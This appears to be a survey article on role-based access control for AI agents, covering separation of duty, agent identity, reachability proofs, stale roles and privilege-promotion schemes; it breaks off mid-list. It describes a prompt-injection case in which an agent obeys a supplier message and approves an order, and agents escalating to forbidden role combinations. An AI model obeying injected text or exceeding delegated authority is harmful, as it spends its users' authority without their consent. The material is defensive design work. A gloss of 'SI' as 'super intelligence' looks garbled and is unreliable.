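# Role-Based Access Control for AI Agents: Contracts, Privilege Promotion and Audit

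## Roles, permissions and AI agents

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines which users of a computer system may perform which operations on which resources. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, which usually match job functions such as nurse or purchasing manager, and then assigns people to those roles, so people get permissions only through their roles. The idea goes back to the shared computer systems of the 1970s, and companies and government agencies have long used it for their human staff.

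Many organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models with tools, memory and instructions that choose and carry out actions towards a goal. An agent that books travel or pays invoices needs permissions, as an employee does. An employer can usually say in advance which permissions a job requires, but an agent's are harder to predict because it works out its own steps from a request in ordinary language, reads material from strangers along the way, and may pass parts of the work to other agents. How far roles can restrict an agent depends on the details of the role-based access control model, which was designed with people in mind.

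### The RBAC model

An access control scheme determines who may do what to which resource. Before RBAC, there were two standard kinds. Under discretionary access control, users decide who else may use the files they control. Under mandatory access control, which suited military systems, the computer compares a file's secrecy label with the reader's clearance. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, argued that neither met the needs of most companies and civilian agencies. Hospital staff do not own the records they handle, so they have no right to grant others access. Similarly, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that right to a nurse. Secrecy labels mainly control who can read a file, but a bank worries at least as much about unauthorised changes. A teller and an accounting supervisor may need identical read and write access to the savings file, the teller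 to enter deposits and the supervisor to make corrections. Read and write permissions alone cannot separate the two jobs, so an RBAC permission covers a particular operation on a particular resource, such as entering a deposit in the savings file.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set three rules for role-based access control. A user can act only through an active role, must be authorised for that role, and can take only the actions it allows. These rules are necessary conditions, not sufficient ones, so the system can restrict a user further within a role. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role but can use only part of it. Task limits for AI agents can be added in the same way.

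Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, restated the scheme as sets and relations. There is a set of users, a set of roles, a set of permissions and a set of sessions. The user assignment relation, UA, is a list of pairs that match users with roles. The permission assignment relation, PA, is a list of pairs that match permissions with roles. Both are many-to-many: one user can hold several roles, and several roles can carry the same permission. A session belongs to a single user, who switches on some or all of their roles for it. The permissions available in session s are then a union over the active roles:

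permissions(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r active in s

A purchasing office might have three roles. The purchasing clerk role gives permission to read the supplier list and draft orders. The purchasing manager role gives permission to read the supplier list and approve orders. The accounts payable manager role gives permission to read approved orders and pay invoices. Ana holds the first two roles and Ben holds the third. The last two rows of the table show an AI agent in the two usual arrangements. In the first, it has its own identity and role. In the second, it acts on Ana's behalf with her roles.

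| User and session | Assigned roles | Active roles | Permissions in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, morning | Purchasing clerk, purchasing manager | Purchasing clerk | Read supplier list, draft orders |
| Ana, afternoon | Purchasing clerk, purchasing manager | Both | Read supplier list, draft orders, approve orders |
| Ben | Accounts payable manager | Accounts payable manager | Read approved orders, pay invoices |
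| AI agent, own identity | Purchasing clerk | Purchasing clerk | Read supplier list, draft orders |
| AI agent, on behalf of Ana, afternoon | Ana's | Both | Read supplier list, draft orders, approve orders |

In the afternoon Ana's permissions are {read supplier list, draft orders} ∪ {read supplier list, approve orders}, which makes three permissions because "read supplier list" is in both sets. In the morning she left the manager role off, so she could not have approved an order by mistake.

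Keeping the two relations separate saves a great deal of administration, because a role's permissions change slowly while people often join, move and leave. A new clerk needs only one new pair in UA. Sandhu and colleagues also described role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The primary-care physician role, for instance, inherits from physician, which inherits from health-care provider. If the office placed purchasing manager above purchasing clerk, Ana would need only the manager assignment and could still open a session as a clerk. The timeline in NIST's *RBAC Library* runs from the 1992 paper through the 1996 framework to 2004, when the American standards bodies ANSI and INCITS adopted a consolidated version as an industry standard.

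### Separation of duty

The 1996 framework also allows constraints on who may hold or use which roles. The most familiar is separation of duty, which forbids any one party to both propose and approve a sensitive action. Most organisations will not let the same person be purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, since that person could order goods from a fictitious supplier and then pay for them.

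*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form of the rule as a pair (role set, n), under which no user may hold n or more roles from the set. For the two manager roles, n is 2. For the four roles that make up a purchasing function, an organisation could set n to 3, so that each user may hold at most two of them. An administrator can check a static rule against the role assignments before anyone logs in. If there is a role hierarchy, the check must also count inherited roles, because a senior role above both manager roles would otherwise give its holder the combination that the rule forbids.

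Dynamic separation of duty lets one person hold conflicting roles but limits how that person uses them. It has two versions. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version, an employee may initiate some payments and authorise others, but may never authorise a payment they initiated, so the system has to check the user's identity as well as the role. In the 2001 version, a user may not have the conflicting roles active at the same time. A cashier who wants to act as cashier supervisor must first drop the cashier role, which forces the cash drawer to close. Taken alone, the 2001 rule would let somebody initiate a payment, drop the first role, take up the other and approve the payment. A person might find that awkward to do unnoticed. The 1992 version offers much better protection for AI agents, because software can switch roles in a fraction of a second.

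Both forms of separation depend on each person having only one user identifier. Sandhu and colleagues pointed out that separation breaks down if one person has two, because the system then counts that person as two people.

### An AI agent with its own identity, or with a user's

Sandhu and colleagues said that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots", but for simplicity they defined a user as a human being. An organisation that deploys an AI agent has to decide again whether an agent can be a user.

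If the agent has its own identity and the clerk role, the log records its actions under that identity, so a reviewer can see which actions came from software. An administrator can also suspend the agent without locking Ana out. But the agent cannot be held accountable, so somebody has to keep a second record of who owns it and who made each request. Without that record, if a dozen staff share the agent, a log entry such as "purchasing agent drafted order 411" does not show who wanted the order. The agent's role may also allow more than the requester's, so an intern with no access to the supplier list could ask the agent what is in it.

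Suppose instead that the agent acts on Ana's behalf with her roles. The log names a person who can answer for each action, and the intern gains no extra permissions by asking the agent, because it then works with the intern's own. But the agent can approve orders because Ana can, even if she asked only for a draft. The log also doesn't show whether Ana or the agent took an action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as "the unit of accountability". When the agent uses Ana's identity, a single principal covers two decision-makers, Ana and the agent.

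Combining these arrangements can also recreate the two-identifier problem from 1996. Suppose the office applies the 1992 rule to its orders, so nobody may approve an order they drafted. The agent drafts an order under its own identity and then approves it on Ana's behalf. The system registers two different users and allows the approval, although one model made both decisions.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose that access systems should be able to tell agent identities from human ones and should link each agent to the specific user it acts for, which in effect keeps both names. Existing delegation standards partly do this. In OAuth, the most common of them, a service issues a token that lets a program act for a user within stated scopes. However, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues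 (2026) observed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary scope, such as one for sending email, does not specify the task or the recipient. A record with both names may still not show whether Ana asked for this particular message.

The concept paper consists largely of questions, and NIST has yet to turn the answers into guidance. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, was still inviting comments in November 2026 on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is its current term for AI.) A NIST post that draws on the responses treats many of the difficulties as decades-old problems in identity management.

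### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial recur throughout the work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that a user or program holds only the permissions its present task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a permission. Ferraiolo and Kuhn broke it into three steps: identify the user's job, determine the smallest set of privileges it requires, and confine the user to that set.

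Least privilege is hard to apply to an AI agent because nobody knows beforehand which permissions its job will require. An agent told to "sort out the late deliveries" may need to read a contract, email a supplier or cancel an order. Booth and colleagues list least privilege for agents with unpredictable actions among their open questions. Sessions help only partly. A person with a powerful role can leave it inactive until it is needed, but the base model leaves that choice to the user, which in this case is the agent. Taking the choice away from the agent requires rules for changing roles while the system runs, which have their own theory. Adopting RBAC also does not guarantee least privilege, since a security officer can make a role as broad as they like.

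Roles are also coarse. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying a rule to attributes of the user, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. A rule might let a purchasing manager approve orders only for her department, below a set value and during office hours.

Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorised. It depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle when an agent calls a tool, meaning that the model's output would cause something outside the model to read, write, compute or send. They treat the model's tool call as a proposal. The surrounding system decides whether to authorise it,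 and an enforcement point outside the model then allows or blocks the action.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A system can check every request and still allow one it should refuse if it checks the wrong party's permissions. The standard example is in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates other programs, permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

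The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user did not. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and could not pass one they did not have.

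An AI agent is repeatedly in the compiler's position. Surapani and colleagues describe five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent and sets its policy, the main agent that plans the work, the sub-agents that take on parts of it, and the tools, such as mailboxes, databases and payment services, that carry out the final operations. At each step, one layer delegates some of its authority to the next. The safe rule is attenuation, under which delegated authority may shrink but never grow. For example, a sub-agent that summarises documents should not inherit permission to edit them. Context can also be lost between layers. The main agent may give a sub-agent only a summary of the request, and the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

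Information also comes back up this chain of authority. An agent may be allowed to read a mailbox, for example, which contains text written by strangers. Prompt injection occurs when an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. Suppose an agent working on Ana's behalf reads a message, apparently from a supplier, asking for an order to go through at once, and the agent approves the order. Every role check passes, because Ana may approve orders. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content from the bottom layer with the authority of the user at the top. This is harder to fix than Hardy's case, because the compiler's programmers knew what each file was for and could have attached a capability to each, whereas a language model receives instructions and outside material as one stream of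 text.

RBAC limits what an agent can do if it follows an injected instruction, but it does not detect the instruction. With only the clerk role, the same agent could at worst have read the supplier list and drafted a bad order.

Surapani and colleagues drew the five-layer hierarchy from a narrative review of 89 sources, as a way of organising the problem. They say that none of the underlying security principles is new, but they found few documented deployments that could reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person had delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

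### Escalation, promotion and contracts

An agent can end up with more authority than it started with through privilege escalation or privilege promotion. Escalation means gaining or using authority beyond what anyone granted. Promotion is a deliberate, authorised increase in an agent's active authority, usually based on its past performance. Both can result in the same permissions. In the 1996 framework, promotion can mean that someone in a separate administrative role adds a pair to UA or PA. Escalation involves no such decision and may leave both relations unchanged. If the agent approves an order that Ana wanted only as a draft, it does something that her role allows but her request did not. This is escalation if the agent was granted authority only for the task, but not if it was granted all the authority of her role.

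RBAC alone does not record the task or control the order of its steps. Sandhu and colleagues noted that a purchase requisition goes through several stages before it becomes an order, and they left the control of such sequences to a layer on top of RBAC. For AI agents, one candidate for that layer is the agent contract, a machine-checkable statement of what an agent may do, may spend or must preserve during a task. One kind is the "authorization envelope" that Surapani and colleagues describe, which lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how many times the agent may delegate. Agent contracts are unrelated to blockchain smart contracts, which are programs on a shared ledger that carry out transactions when their conditions hold. An agent contract needs no ledger, and an ordinary enforcement point can check it.

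There are several kinds of evidence about how role-based access control works with AI agents. Formal theory can prove what a set of role rules will ever permit, if its assumptions fit the system. Design proposals describe mechanisms for privilege promotion and contracts. Controlled experiments run particular models on particular tasks under different permission schemes, with and without attacks, and count the outcomes. Measurements, surveys and case reports describe deployed systems, where causes are harder to isolate. Audit logs show individual actions, and their value as evidence depends on what the system recorded at the time.

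## What theory shows about roles that are assigned dynamically

Dynamic role assignment means that a rule or another agent gives, changes or removes roles while the system runs. An AI agent may need a new role within minutes, for instance when it has finished reading error logs and has to release a fix, whereas a purchasing clerk may keep the same role for years. Changes that are harmless individually can together produce a combination of roles that nobody intended. Researchers have studied such sequences of changes since the late 1990s, at first for large companies where many administrators assign roles to staff.

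### ARBAC97

A large organisation can have thousands of roles and hundreds of thousands of users, too many for one small security team to manage. Some older systems let a junior security officer manage a few roles, but gave that officer complete control over them, including the power to add anyone. *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposed a narrower delegation that uses RBAC to administer RBAC. Administrative roles, which are separate from ordinary roles, carry permission to change who holds which ordinary role.

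The central rule has this form:

can_assign(a, c, {r₁, r₂, …})

A member of administrative role a may assign a user to any role in the braces if the user's current roles satisfy condition c. The condition can require some roles and forbid others. For example, "Analyst ∧ ¬Reviewer" requires the user to be an Analyst and not a Reviewer. Another rule, can_revoke(a, {r₁, r₂, …}), lets a member of a remove users from the listed roles, and has no condition. ARBAC97 also governs changes to a role's permissions and to the role hierarchy, but most later theory treats those as fixed and covers only which users hold which roles.

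In the paper's example, the security officer for one engineering project can enrol members of the engineering department as engineers on that project. The officer cannot appoint the project lead or enrol anyone from outside the department. Even the most senior security officer has to enrol a newcomer in the department before giving them a higher role.

Unlike the 1996 framework, the ARBAC97 paper describes a user as "a human being or an autonomous agent", and its formal rules work the same way for both.

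### A worked example of reachability

It is hard to tell from a list of such rules what they permit in combination. Stoller, Yang and colleagues (2010) give the standard form of this problem, called user-role reachability, in *Symbolic reachability analysis for parameterized administrative role-based access control*. The problem is to determine whether a given set of administrators, starting from the current role assignments, can make a sequence of changes permitted by the administrative rules after which a target user holds every role in a set of goal roles.

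Suppose a software company runs AI agents in three roles. Analysts read logs, Reviewers approve code for release, and Deployers release it. The company does not want any agent to approve code and also release it. A Coordinator, which is an administrative role, works under two rules:

can_assign(Coordinator, Analyst ∧ ¬Reviewer, {Deployer})

can_assign(Coordinator, Analyst, {Reviewer})

One agent starts as an Analyst. Whether it can end up with both of the other roles depends on the order of the assignments.

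| Order of assignment | Roles after one assignment | Result of the next assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, then Deployer | Analyst, Reviewer | Refused, because the agent is a Reviewer |
| Deployer, then Reviewer | Analyst, Deployer | Allowed: the agent is Analyst, Deployer and Reviewer |

So the goal {Deployer, Reviewer} is reachable. The Deployer rule forbids the combination, but the system checks that rule only when somebody assigns Deployer. One Coordinator could make the agent a Deployer on Monday and another could make it a Reviewer on Thursday without either breaking a rule.

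The company can repair this either by adding "¬Deployer" to the condition for Reviewer or by declaring the two roles mutually exclusive, which is the static separation of duty that the NIST standard defines. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) shows that the two repairs are interchangeable. To replace an exclusion between two roles, one adds "not the other role" to every rule that assigns either of them.

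Even the repaired rules leave a gap if Coordinators may also revoke roles. An agent could approve a change in one role and release it in the other without ever holding both at once, as under the 2001 rule on active roles. The answer to the reachability question would still be no, so the company would also need Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version of separation of duty.

### How hard the question is to answer

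With three roles, one can list every case by hand, but n roles give 2ⁿ possible sets of roles for a single user, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 roles. In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the equivalent question for access control systems in general is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly in every case. The question is decidable for RBAC because its rules have more structure, but it can still be very hard.

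Jha and colleagues worked out how hard it is to decide whether one user can ever hold one role, and how the difficulty depends on which features the rules use. They assume that nobody changes the permissions of roles or the hierarchy, and that applying the rules never changes who the administrators are.

| Conditions in the assignment rules | Revocation | Mutually exclusive roles | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
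| Require and forbid roles | Yes | Yes or no | PSPACE-complete |
| Only require roles | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Require and forbid roles | No | Yes or no | NP-complete |
| Only require roles | No | Yes | NP-complete |
| Only require roles | Yes | No | Polynomial time |
| No conditions | Yes | Yes | Polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the policy's size, which is usually manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed sequence of assignments, but no known method quickly finds a working sequence in every case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. Without revocation, a user can gain each role only once, so a sequence has at most as many steps as there are roles. With revocation, an administrator may have to add and remove roles many times to satisfy successive conditions, and the shortest sequence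 that reaches the goal can be exponentially long.

If the conditions only require roles and there are no exclusions, gaining one role never prevents gaining another. A program can therefore keep adding every role the rules allow until nothing changes, then check whether the goal role is among them. This method no longer works if a condition forbids a role, because the order of assignment then matters, as it did for the Deployer.

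This is a problem for anyone who wants to assign roles to AI agents dynamically and prove that the rules are safe. Separation of duty needs rules that forbid some combinations of roles, and a career path in which an agent must be an Analyst before it becomes a Deployer needs rules that make one role a prerequisite for another. Checking whether the rules are safe can be easy when they include only one of these features, but it is hard when they include both, even if roles are never revoked.

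A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solved quickly in practice. Jha and colleagues tested two existing kinds of software, a logic programming system and a model checker (a program that searches the states a system can reach), on a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory. They first removed rules that could not affect the answer, and the number of rules left mattered much more than the number of roles. On one randomly generated policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, only 20 rules remained, and both programs finished in under a second. Neither finished on that policy when the irrelevant rules were left in. A smaller policy with 25 roles and 79 rules was harder because 57 rules remained. The model checker took 73 seconds, and the logic programming system ran out of memory after 17 minutes.

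### Roles with parameters

An agent that deploys code usually needs access to only one repository. An administrator can write a single role that takes the repository as a parameter, such as Deployer(repository), instead of a separate role for each one. Stoller and colleagues extended ARBAC97 to support roles of this kind. With their extension, one rule can let the chair of any department appoint that department's staff to its admissions committee, while plain ARBAC97 would need a rule for every department.

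They proved that reachability becomes undecidable if a parameter can take infinitely many values. Their proof translates a planning problem already known to be undecidable into assignment rules. If each parameter has a fixed, finite list of values, reachability remains decidable, since one can write out every combination as an ordinary role. But the list can be long. Stony Brook University, where two of the researchers worked, had over 2,000 class sections each semester.

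Although the problem is undecidable in general, Stoller and colleagues also gave a search method that always finishes if each rule requires at most one role, or if no role is needed, directly or indirectly, to obtain itself. Both of their case studies met both conditions, and they expect most real policies to meet at least one, because people usually rise from junior roles to senior ones. The method also errs on the safe side, because a goal that is unreachable with infinitely many possible repositories is also unreachable with any finite number. A company whose agents keep creating new repositories would therefore not need to repeat the proof each time.

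### Whom the proof has to trust

The analysis must also specify which administrators to include. If it includes a chief security officer who can assign any role to anyone, every role is reachable and the analysis is useless. *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* (Li and Tripunitara, 2006) therefore divides administrators into trusted and untrusted. Trusted administrators could break a security requirement, but the analysis assumes that they won't. The proof then covers everything that untrusted administrators could do.

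They were concerned with organisations such as Dresdner Bank, whose RBAC system had around 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. A bank of that size has to delegate role assignment, and so gives up some of the central control that was a reason for adopting RBAC. Their analysis lets the bank find out how much it has given up.

In their example, a manager may make any full-time engineer a project lead, and the human resources department may make anyone full-time. Alice is a part-time engineer, Bob is a manager, and Carol works in human resources. If Carol is a trusted user, she makes no assignments in the analysis, so Alice cannot become a project lead. If nobody is trusted, Alice can become one, because Carol can make her full-time and Bob can then promote her. The organisation's control over who becomes a project lead therefore depends on Carol as well as on the managers.

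Many useful questions of this kind can be answered quickly, including whether a given person could ever get a permission, whether a given person will always keep one, and whether two roles could ever share a member. Li and Tripunitara showed that other questions, such as whether every holder of one permission will always belong to a particular role, are intractable in general. However, their results apply only to policies without conditions that forbid a role or rules that make roles mutually exclusive, so they would not cover the company with the Deployer rule.

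Trusted users may make changes that the analysis leaves out, but the assumption of trust also requires them to run the analysis on each proposed change first and go ahead only if the requirement still holds. Only trusted users may alter the administrative rules. Li and Tripunitara accepted that "it is impossible to completely eliminate the need to trust people".

Extending that trust to an AI agent that assigns roles to other agents would be unwise, because a prompt injection could lead it to skip the analysis. Treating the agent as untrusted is safer. The analysis then covers every sequence of permitted assignments, so the proof holds even if the agent follows an attacker's instructions. Alternatively, an enforcement point outside the model could run the analysis on each assignment the agent proposes and refuse any that would make a forbidden combination reachable.

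But agents can influence roles and policies without having any administrative role. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes an agent that writes something an authorised person adopts. Suppose an agent drafts the labels that classify a company's files, a manager accepts them, and a rule opens every file labelled "public" to all Analysts. The agent has helped decide what Analysts can read, but the rule has not changed, so a tool that compares two versions of the policy would find no difference. ARBAC97 cannot represent this influence. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) identifies a related problem in coding agents, where the right to answer a permission prompt can include the right to change the policy for later actions. If an organisation leaves such people or programs off its list of administrators, a proof based on that list may be valid but will cover the wrong set of administrators.

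### When agents assign roles to agents

Most of the theory also depends on the separate-administration restriction, under which rules cannot assign or revoke administrative roles or include them in their conditions. The set of administrators therefore stays the same throughout the analysis. This greatly simplifies the problem, because each user's roles then change independently of everyone else's, and the analysis can follow the target user alone.

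Real organisations do not always separate the roles that assign other roles from the roles that are assigned. Yang, Gofman and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, give the example of a university where the head of a department can appoint a lecturer to the admissions committee, and the committee can admit students. To find out whether a given person could become a student, the analysis must also cover who could join the committee, so it has to track every user.

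For AI agents, the restriction holds in the simplest arrangement, where a person appoints one main agent as Coordinator and that agent gives only ordinary roles, such as Analyst, to its sub-agents. It fails if the main agent can appoint another Coordinator, for example so that a sub-agent can recruit its own helpers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that such systems may need "meta-permissions", which govern what permissions an agent may grant to others. A meta-permission is an administrative permission, so administration is no longer separate if one agent can give a meta-permission to another.

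The question remains decidable for a fixed set of agents. Jha and colleagues noted that it stays within PSPACE even without the restriction, but the number of states to search grows much faster. Yang and colleagues ran an earlier program on a model university policy with 150 users, and it failed to finish four of eight test questions within six hours. They then developed several ways to skip users and rules that could not affect the answer. With all of these combined, the analysis finished every question they tried on a policy with 845 users, 32 roles and 407 rules. They also cite a result by Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato that any reachable goal can be reached with at most one more user than there are administrative roles. The university policy has 13 administrative roles, so 14 users are always enough. By the same result, a company with 10,000 agents and five administrative roles would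 need to consider only six agents at a time, although it would still have to find the right six.

The number of agents may also change during a task. Armando and Ranise (2010) pointed out in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* that a proof for 1,000 users and 150 roles no longer applies once either number changes. Their method gives results that hold for any finite number of users and roles, which suits systems that often start and stop sub-agents, but it allows only a restricted use of forbidden roles.

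An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting who may appoint administrators. Under a condition that Yang and colleagues call hierarchical role assignment, the holder of a role may appoint others only to administrative roles at or below that role's level. The new administrator then gets no power that the appointing one lacked, and the simpler analysis works again. *When Answering Is Administering* notes a similar safeguard in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, where a user can create a role only with permissions that the user already holds. For agents, such a restriction applies attenuation to administrative authority. But hierarchical role assignment is easy to break, and even the university policy breaks it for the roles that appoint graduate and honours students.

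### The assumption that code behaves as its role expects

All of these proofs concern which roles an agent can hold, not what it does with them. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) argue that RBAC implicitly assumes that code running under a role behaves as expected for that role. A conventional payroll program with access to salary records calculates salaries because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. An AI agent with the same access works out its own steps and so, in their words, "writes what the role means".

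They give the example of an agent that has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Even if an administrator trimmed the agent's permissions to exactly what the outside service requires, the permissions would still be excessive, because the local plan would not disclose the records to anyone. The smallest set of permissions therefore depends on which plan the agent chooses.

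Wei and Xiong's argument is strongest where an agent replaces a conventional program. It is weaker where the agent replaces a person, because people also interpret their roles. A purchasing manager decides which orders to approve, and RBAC has never specified how. The argument is still serious in that case, because an employee generally knows what the job is for, can lose it for misusing a permission, and does not take instructions from every document they read. Wei and Xiong propose a model that limits the effects of actions instead of access to tools, but their argument is conceptual, and they have not measured how the model works in deployed systems.

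Their diagnosis does not invalidate the reachability theorems. If an agent cannot reach the Deployer role, it cannot use that role's permissions, whatever it plans. But a proof that the agent will only ever hold the Analyst role does not show that it will use that role's permissions only for analysis.

### Roles that outlive their task

ARBAC97 specifies who may revoke a role but does not require anyone to do so. It also checks a condition only when a role is assigned. If a Coordinator gives an Analyst the Deployer role and later removes the Analyst role, the agent remains a Deployer, though it no longer meets the condition for becoming one. Stoller and colleagues give an example with a similar sequence, in which a user needs one role to obtain a second and must then lose the first to obtain a third.

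Such leftovers are likely to be more common among agents than employees, because an agent's work changes faster. *MI9* (2025) points out that systems typically check roles at start-up or when a session begins. An agent that moved from data analysis to configuring systems would therefore keep its database access unless something prompted a new check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a sub-agent can carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and that a stored copy of some data can remain available after the agent has lost access to the original. Revoking a role does not stop the sub-agent or remove the copy.

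The problem mainly affects agents that run continuously, since agents that stop after a single task have their permissions reset. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on continuously running agents, an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent for it has lapsed, and usually no mechanism detects this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends an off-boarding process that, as well as ending the agent's session, deletes its identity from every access list so that it keeps no privileges after it stops running.

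A stale role also affects which other roles an agent can get, because any role it keeps can satisfy the condition for another. Revoking the stale role promptly stops the agent from using it to get others, but can also make the agent eligible for roles that agents holding the revoked role cannot get.

### The multiplication of narrow roles

If an agent interprets its role too freely, the designer can make the role narrower. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives a procedure for this. The designer groups the steps of the work, gives each group a role with access to only the data those steps use, and splits any role that reaches data its steps do not need. A mistake by one agent then affects less of the system.

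Making roles more specific increases their number. Surapani and colleagues note that a "support assistant" role covers permissions that ought to vary with the user, the customer relationship, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. Suppose a company wants to separate 10 types of user, 5 customer relationships, 4 ticket states and 3 levels of sensitivity. It would need 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600 roles to replace one, a problem security specialists call role explosion. The company would also need rules for assigning those roles, and the number of relevant rules slowed the analysis in Jha and colleagues' tests. If separate teams can define their own roles, as in the system that *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes, the number of roles grows without anyone planning it.

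Companies have often used role mining to keep the number of roles down. A program finds a small set of roles that fits the permissions people have held in the past. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a newly deployed agent has no such history. Even where a record exists, it shows the permissions users had, which may be more than they needed.

Parameters reduce the number of roles, since one Deployer(repository) role can replace hundreds. Another option is not to use roles for the finest distinctions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could set an employee's permissions separately for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. The paper's system still bases permissions partly on the role, together with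 a general policy and the details of the task.

### Roles as an outer limit

This suggests a more modest use of roles, to set the most an agent could ever do while something else decides what it may do now. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes that an agent start with little authority and acquire more as it needs it, but only within an envelope defined by its owner. The infrastructure system that lets teams write their own roles also sets a maximum for each agent, regardless of the permissions it inherits through those roles. Neither arrangement requires the agent's behavior to match its role, so a role too broad to describe the task well can still be a useful boundary.

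If roles change while the agent runs, however, its current role is not the boundary. The boundary has to include every role the agent could reach:

outer limit(u) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r that user u can reach

Here PA is again the list that matches permissions with roles. For the software company, the outer limit of an agent that is now only an Analyst already includes the permission to release code. An administrator who looked only at the agent's current role would underestimate the damage it could do. The formula also ignores which roles an agent can hold together. Under the repaired rules, an agent can reach either Deployer or Reviewer but can never hold both at once, so the company also needs the separate answer about whether an agent can hold the pair.

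Limiting what each agent can do does not limit what the agents can do together on a task. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents, each permitted to make one purchase, can make two purchases between them. Reachability analysis would not detect this, because each agent has only the role it should have.

### What the worst case leaves out

A proof that a role is unreachable is a strong result, as long as its assumptions hold, because it rules out every sequence of permitted changes. A finding that a role is reachable is much weaker evidence of danger, because it shows only that at least one sequence exists. That sequence may be a single step, or it may be very long and require several administrators to act in an unlikely order. The answer is "yes" in either case, with no estimate of how likely the sequence is.

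The published tests cannot be used to estimate how often AI agents end up with roles they should not have. Jha and colleagues generated some of their policies at random and built others by hand so that an unsafe state could be reached only after many steps. Yang and colleagues used a model of a university's policy and discarded the easiest questions. These are reasonable ways to test how fast a program runs, but they are not samples of the rules that companies write for AI agents. The tests also do not include an agent that asks for roles or a Coordinator that decides whether to grant them. To make the estimate, researchers would need to record the assignments that real systems make and count the harmful combinations among them.

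## Proposals for promoting agents to higher privilege

Role rules can limit the most an agent may do, but an organisation still has to decide how much authority to give each agent at a given time. An agent saves little time if a person must approve every action, but if it starts with all the authority it might need, its first serious mistake can do a lot of damage. A common proposal is to start a new agent with little authority and promote it as it builds up a record of good work, as many employers do with new staff.

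*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a simple promotion scheme with five levels of authority, numbered 0 to 4. An agent moves up after verified good performance over a minimum number of review cycles, and moves down automatically after a verified incident or a sustained fall in its reputation. This keeps its authority in proportion to the evidence about it, so early mistakes do less harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests a lighter scheme for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, in which a reputation score above a threshold can earn an agent standing permissions. More detailed schemes differ in how they define good performance and who approves a promotion.

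### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) tracks an agent's authority separately for each skill, so learning to draft client letters gives an agent no authority to send invoices. At first the agent only observes people at work. At level L0 it writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. At L1 it produces work intended for use, but a person must approve each item before it takes effect. At L2 it acts alone under monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

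To enter L0, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after an observation period. For each later promotion, the system divides its outputs for the skill into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The agent moves up only if all of these conditions hold:

- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier.
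- ρ is at or below a set limit.
- Enough outputs in the window pass a quality test, if the organisation has a validated one.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

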